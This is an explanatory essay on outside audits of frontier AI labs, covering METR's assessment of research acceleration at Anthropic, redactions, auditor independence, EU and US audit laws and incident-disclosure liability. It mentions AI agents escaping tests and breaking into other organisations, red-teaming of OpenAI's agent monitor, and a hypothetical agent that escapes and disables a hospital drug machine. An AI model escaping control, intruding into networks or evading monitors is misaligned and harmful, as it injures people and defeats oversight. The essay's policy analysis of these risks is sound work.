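In its largest study of Anthropic so far, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, overlapping with the new access for only about two weeks, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

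The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared how quickly the index rose in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{points gained per month since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per month before October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

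METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

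METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated research in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This review shows that internal documents can tell an auditor things that testing the public model could not. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that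 one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

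The redacted material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, so readers have an important conclusion without the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz also thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it was free to publish. He may be right, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure what to make of it.

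Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company about the report on November 27. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, and that the material was highly commercially sensitive (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

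The redactions have a serious justification, since publishing a method for faster AI research would help Anthropic's competitors, and a faster race would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

The risk of helping competitors is also a better reason for not publishing the evidence than for keeping it from every government official. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, could read the full report in confidence and then tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also agree to publish redacted passages after a fixed time, since most research methods lose their value as competitors catch up.

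### Which assurance level METR reached

The October review probably falls short of AAL-1, because METR checked the argument in one company document and didn't test a system. Such a check can expose weak reasoning, but not a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the document.

The November assessment went beyond AAL-1 in access, because METR saw sensitive data and could compare it with what staff said. It still fell short of AAL-2 overall, because it dealt with one question, while AAL-2 requires a broader look at risks across the company. METR also depended on data Anthropic provided, without unrestricted access to the systems that produced it. If Anthropic had left an unusually strong model out of the data, METR might not have noticed.

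Six people with almost the same tools as the company's risk team could plausibly reach AAL-2 over several months, provided they can choose what to look at. They could not reach AAL-4, because they would have no way to rule out deliberate deception.

The levels measure how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company, but not how much of the auditor's work readers can check for themselves. A heavily redacted AAL-2 audit may give readers less to check than a fully published AAL-1 audit, so an audit report should state both its level and how much of the important evidence is public.

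### Money and other ties

METR took no payment for the November assessment. Donors fund METR, and it doesn't accept compensation for its work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It did use free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

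Social ties can also compromise an auditor's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if held to the standards for financial auditors, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. This is a reasonable concern, though few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people know each other. METR could at least keep staff with close personal ties to a company off that company's audits.

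Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, attacking its newest models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

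Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its managers have a lot invested in the relationship and may not welcome a report that puts customers off Claude. On the other hand, Accenture uses Claude so heavily that it has its own reasons to want it to be safe.

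Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. All the main alternatives have weaknesses:

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Available now, and can pay for large teams | The auditor may fear losing the work |
| Donations | The company can't cut the budget | Donors may lose interest or have their own agenda |
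| A pool that all developers pay into | No single company controls the money | Developers could jointly starve a critic |
| Government | Can require companies to contribute | Political pressure, and slow budgets |

Five developers could match Anthropic's spending of $1 billion over five years by each paying $40 million a year into a pool. If one withdrew in anger, the auditors would lose 20% of their budget. The pool would work only if an independent board chose the auditors and the developers committed their money several years ahead.

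Independent funding would not remove a company's control over access. Even with ten times its budget, METR could not continue an audit if Anthropic disabled its accounts. The contract should therefore require the company to give notice and a public reason before it ends an audit early.

### The terms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers' terms are harder to compare because many of the details are private. The best evidence comes from the spring pilot, in which METR assessed internal models at four companies, including OpenAI and Google. METR could read the models' reasoning and gave each company a private report. Each company then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

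According to a reader's comment under METR's report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the pilot at any time without the public knowing, that it objected to redactions only in fairly serious cases, and that it avoided some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

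| Work | What METR could see | The company's control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Reasoning records and answers to an "assurance checklist" | Unclear | METR redacted three kinds of detail |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, spring 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and other non-public evidence | Approval of non-public evidence; the right to leave quietly | METR published a joint report in May |
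| Anthropic, October 2026 review | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Anthropic, November 2026 assessment | Extensive internal data and about fifteen staff | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The GPT-5 redactions were comparatively harmless. Sato, who works at METR, listed them as details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic, because METR saw much less sensitive material in 2025, so there was less to redact.

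OpenAI has since let outsiders see more. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's terms kept them from examining how well its safeguards had worked. A limit on scope can hide more than a redaction, because the auditor never learns what is missing. OpenAI's November agreements with assessors also seem not to give them employee-level access.

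Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published its current terms for outside evaluators. If it still uses the terms of the spring pilot, it can decide which of its non-public evidence reaches readers. Anthropic, by contrast, has at least accepted that METR may report that material was redacted and how important it was.

### Credibility without oversight

Audits can make a company look safer without making it safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

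METR's reviews of Anthropic are narrow too. They cover misalignment and automated research, and would probably not have caught the chatbot that recommended dangerous doses of a painkiller. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover false medical information and harms such as addiction to AI. METR can't be expected to do everything, but a reader who learns that it has "employee-like access" may wrongly assume that somebody has checked the whole company.

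More broadly, Gyges complains that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors and has to obey their orders.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Researchers can't develop those methods if they have to rely on experts' private judgement. For example, other researchers can't correct or improve the missing bottleneck analysis because they haven't read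 it.

Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoning. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards and say audits should complement regulation, not replace it.

METR's record so far suggests that its work is more than publicity. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that the company's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one. Those criticisms are better evidence of independence than the headline finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast. METR published that finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have taken it as good news.

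The complaint that auditors lack authority is much harder to answer. When METR found that the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, it could publish that view, but it could not order the company to add safeguards or delay a release, and it could not overrule the redactions. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than the company decide who can read the full report.

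## Laws on audits, and the legal risks for companies that disclose

METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. Laws could compel access, but few do yet. Among authorities in Europe and the United States, the European Commission has the strongest legal power to make a frontier developer open its models to outsiders. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California is preparing rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one.

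| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom a developer must let in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Qualified outside evaluators, if the developer has signed |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; audits start on January 1, 2028 | An auditor the developer hires each year |
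| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; criteria for auditors due by 2028, a register by 2029 | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Paris Call | Voluntary pledges | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act | Proposals in Congress | Nobody yet |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Nobody yet |

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

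The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model. The office may check whether the developer is complying with the AI Act if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

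Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the tests secret.

A developer that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the EU AI Act.

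The Commission may struggle to use these powers often. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have worked with several developers, so a strict reading of this rule would leave few candidates. The regulation doesn't ban such experts outright, and the Commission will probably have to accept some of them.

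So far the AI Office seems to have asked developers for information but not for access to their models. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission said it had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests after their agents had broken into other organisations and the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If their answers are also insufficient, Article 92 would allow the AI Office to request access to the models.

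OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that the Act doesn't apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers of the most capable models must address risks that stem from "development" as well as use.

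The Commission's case seems fairly strong if the model, or a closely related one, was already on sale. It is weaker if the company never released the model. An agent that breaks into a real network has reached the real world, but the developer can reply that it never meant to test the agent there. If the courts accept that reply, the Commission will have much weaker powers over the internal tests that caused most of the trouble in 2026 than over finished products.

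### What signatories of the EU code have agreed to

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. Signatories to the code of practice, however, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for its most serious risks, and to give them adequate access, information and time. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, maintain good information security and protect commercial secrets. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

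A company can skip outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks. But it gives companies little reason to help new evaluators get started. Companies also choose their own evaluators under the code, so the Commission's power to appoint experts remains an important safeguard.

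### Illinois, California and New York

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

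The engrossed Illinois bill gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company publishes. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It must describe and justify each kind of redaction.

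The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own safety framework and published what the law requires. If the company promised three weeks of biological testing in its framework and managers allowed four days, the auditor should report a material deviation. The auditor might find nothing wrong with the same four days if the company had promised only "appropriate testing". A company with a vague framework can therefore pass more easily, and the law gives the state no clear power to reject such a framework.

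Auditors will also lack settled methods. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy problem. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes NIST's voluntary risk framework from 2023 as the closest thing to a common standard.

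Illinois officials may not see the full report either. The bill gives the state's emergency agency and Attorney General only a redacted copy, even if they request the report. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. Giving them the full report in confidence would have been simpler and more useful.

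California's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that no company has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

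A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who wants a job at the company could therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

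Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That may be true of new legislation, but even Illinois won't require its first audit until 2028.

### Pledges and bills

The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call in November promised outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to demand access. A US company that breaks a clear public promise may still face a claim that it deceived consumers, but a promise to test "where appropriate"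 is too vague to help such a claim much.

Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals, none of which was law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced with bipartisan support in July and has since revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release.

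The SAFE AI Act would expand audit access the most, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would probably not arrive until mid-2028, several months after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

### What the law allows a company to withhold

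Companies give several legal reasons for withholding information. Most of them are much better reasons for not publishing a document than for keeping it from an auditor or regulator.

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company loses legal protection for a trade secret if it publishes it, but not if it shows it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential. Illinois lets companies require auditors to read documents on site and lets them restrict the auditors' notes. In EU proceedings, the Commission can ask a company to justify each claimed secret and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A similar rule would have helped readers of the METR report from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

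Users' privacy is a stronger objection when logs contain ordinary conversations. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits the data to what the purpose requires. US law is less comprehensive, but some federal and state laws restrict the disclosure of private communications. The usual remedy is to share only the relevant sessions and remove names first.

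Privacy seldom blocks disclosure completely. In late 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case, with identifying details removed. Removal can miss some of these details, because people type their names, illnesses and employers into chats, so recipients should also have to keep the logs confidential. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold logs of internal tests, which mostly record what AI agents did.

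Contracts with customers can also require secrecy. For example, a developer whose agent makes wrong payments at a bank may have promised not to reveal anything about the bank's systems. Such contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, often after notice to the customer, so they hinder voluntary reports more than compulsory ones. A developer can leave the bank's name out of a report, or write future contracts to allow confidential reports to auditors and safety agencies.

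Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and exchanging plans or prices can be evidence of such an agreement. The law doesn't stop a company from reporting an incident to a regulator or giving an auditor its logs. Telling a rival that a jailbreak works on both companies' models is unlikely to be illegal, but agreeing with the rival to delay a release is much riskier. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting exchanges to technical safety information, keeping sales staff out, and using a neutral body to pass on warnings. The United States created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats in 2015, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025. A permanent exemption that clearly covers AI safety incidents would be worth having.

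Security classification can block disclosure almost completely, but it applies to fewer documents than companies might suggest. In the United States, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer can't make its own incident report secret by calling it a matter of national security. If the incident happened on a military network, though, showing the report to an auditor without a security clearance could be a crime. Some nuclear weapons information is restricted even if a private company produced it, which matters for tests of whether a model can help build a bomb. Secret material usually goes in an annex for cleared auditors, with an unclassified summary for everyone else.

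### When a candid report becomes evidence

Fear of lawsuits may deter companies from writing reports more than any of these rules do. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies to contribute, but he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years they mostly haven't. He blames tort law, under which someone has to show harm to win damages. A company's careful records of harm may therefore become evidence against it. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

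In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company can withhold confidential legal advice and documents it prepared because it expected a lawsuit, but it must still disclose relevant facts even if it has told them to its lawyers. Courts also consider why a report was written when deciding whether a company can withhold it. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had overseen the work, because the bank would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit.

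That reasoning works against developers. Under the federal guidance, they should analyse the root cause of every control incident, so they can hardly claim they did the analysis only for their lawyers. Prosecutors can usually obtain the same records with a subpoena, and a company, unlike a person, can't refuse on the grounds that the records would incriminate it.

McGregor suggests that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could improve products at companies that would otherwise write nothing down. But it could leave engineers with a list of fixes and no record of why they need them, and auditors with even less information. It would be safer to write a factual account first and put the legal advice in a separate document.

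The new state laws add little to a victim's right to sue. The frontier AI laws in Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California's does not, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Victims can still sue for negligence under older law and use an incident report as evidence. All three states exempt these reports from public records requests, but the exemptions don't help the company in such a lawsuit because they cover only the state's copy.

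### One report and three requests

Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent escapes from a test, enters a Chicago hospital's network and disables a drug-dispensing machine. A patient is seriously injured. The developer's engineers find that someone left an internet connection open, and that a colleague had warned managers about it a month earlier. Their report also contains training details, some patients' names and two pages of advice from an outside law firm.

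| Who asks | What they would probably get | Likely terms |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Attorney General | Everything except the legal advice | Confidential; officials may need a subpoena |
| The annual auditor | Everything except the legal advice and patients' names | Read on site, with limits on notes and copies |
| The injured patient's lawyer | The cause, the warning and the relevant technical details | A court order limiting who may read the secrets, and only after a lawsuit begins |

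The regulator would first receive only a short incident report, since Illinois law requires no more. The Attorney General could probably get the full analysis by opening an investigation. The AI Office might also ask for it if the EU AI Act covers the model. In EU competition cases, confidentiality protects legal advice from independent European lawyers but not from a company's in-house lawyers. If the same rule applied under the AI Act, the Commission could obtain in-house legal advice that a US court would protect.

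The auditor has a good claim because the safety framework must explain how the company responds to critical incidents, and this is one. The company would worry about the two pages of legal advice. In most US courts, showing such advice to an outsider ends its protection, so the patient's lawyer could then demand it. Keeping the advice in a separate file avoids the problem. Congress lets banks show confidential legal advice to their supervisors without losing protection against anyone else. The same rule could reasonably apply to AI developers and their regulators.

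**The patient's lawyer** would wait longest, possibly for years. A judge would probably order the company to hand over the report, with other patients' names removed and the training details restricted to lawyers and experts. The warning would be the most valuable part, because it shows that managers knew of the danger. Under federal rules of evidence, the lawyer generally couldn't use the company's later repair to prove negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing a danger by the fear of looking guilty. The rule usually doesn't cover an analysis of what went wrong.

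In Europe, the patient might have another way to get the evidence if a product on sale had caused the injury. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software, apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A judge can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Those rules would probably not help someone injured by a model still being tested.

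### Should companies that report early get legal shelter?

GovAI and others want governments to consider protecting companies that report early. The case for this is easy to see from a company's position. Suppose a victim could claim $50 million, and a candid report would raise the chance of the victim winning from 10% to 30%. The report then costs the company an expected $10 million:

$$(0.30-0.10)\times \$50\text{ million}=\$10\text{ million}$$

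The maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, so even a company certain to be caught would save money by staying silent. Legal protection for companies that disclose could remove much of that incentive, and the public would learn about a dangerous flaw before it injured more people.

Shielding a company's incident analysis from use in lawsuits would harm victims. An injured patient can't inspect the developer's computers, and the company's analysis may be the only readable account of what happened. Without it, the patient's lawyer would have to pay experts to reconstruct the incident from millions of log entries. A company could also report quickly only to keep damaging evidence out of court. The shield would also weaken the threat of damages, which gives companies a reason to prevent incidents.

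Lawmakers could raise the penalty for not reporting incidents instead of giving legal protection to companies that disclose them. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, so even a 5% chance of the maximum is an expected cost of €15 million. But large fines work only if somebody discovers the incident. They also encourage companies to report the minimum, while legal protection makes them more willing to explain the cause. Larger fines and legal protection would probably both be useful.

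Aviation is weaker evidence for protecting companies from lawsuits than supporters of that protection often assume. NASA's reporting scheme protects pilots from action by the regulator, but it doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits by injured passengers. Crash investigations are a closer parallel, because the safety board's conclusions can't be used as evidence in damages suits. But courts can generally use its investigators' factual findings, so passengers can still prove what happened.

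A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure offers a good model. It keeps the required report, and drafts written only to prepare it, out of discovery and trials, but it doesn't protect records that exist for other reasons. Under a similar rule, the developer in the hospital case could safely send the government a frank report, while the patient's lawyer could still obtain the logs and the colleague's warning, and question the engineers under oath. The original root-cause analysis should also stay available, because the company needed it to repair the system.

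California considered much broader protection from liability. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. This is a sensible compromise because a careful developer can use a good audit in its defense, and a victim can use a bad one as evidence. Certifying a model before an incident also does nothing to encourage the company to report what went wrong afterwards.

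Detailed records can help defendants too. Hoefer argues that they would let courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. A developer that had tested its controls properly and was surprised by a new kind of escape would want a judge to see that evidence. Legal protection for disclosure matters most to companies that ignored a warning, so it should require them to tell the victim promptly, keep the underlying records and fix the fault. A company that lied should lose the protection.
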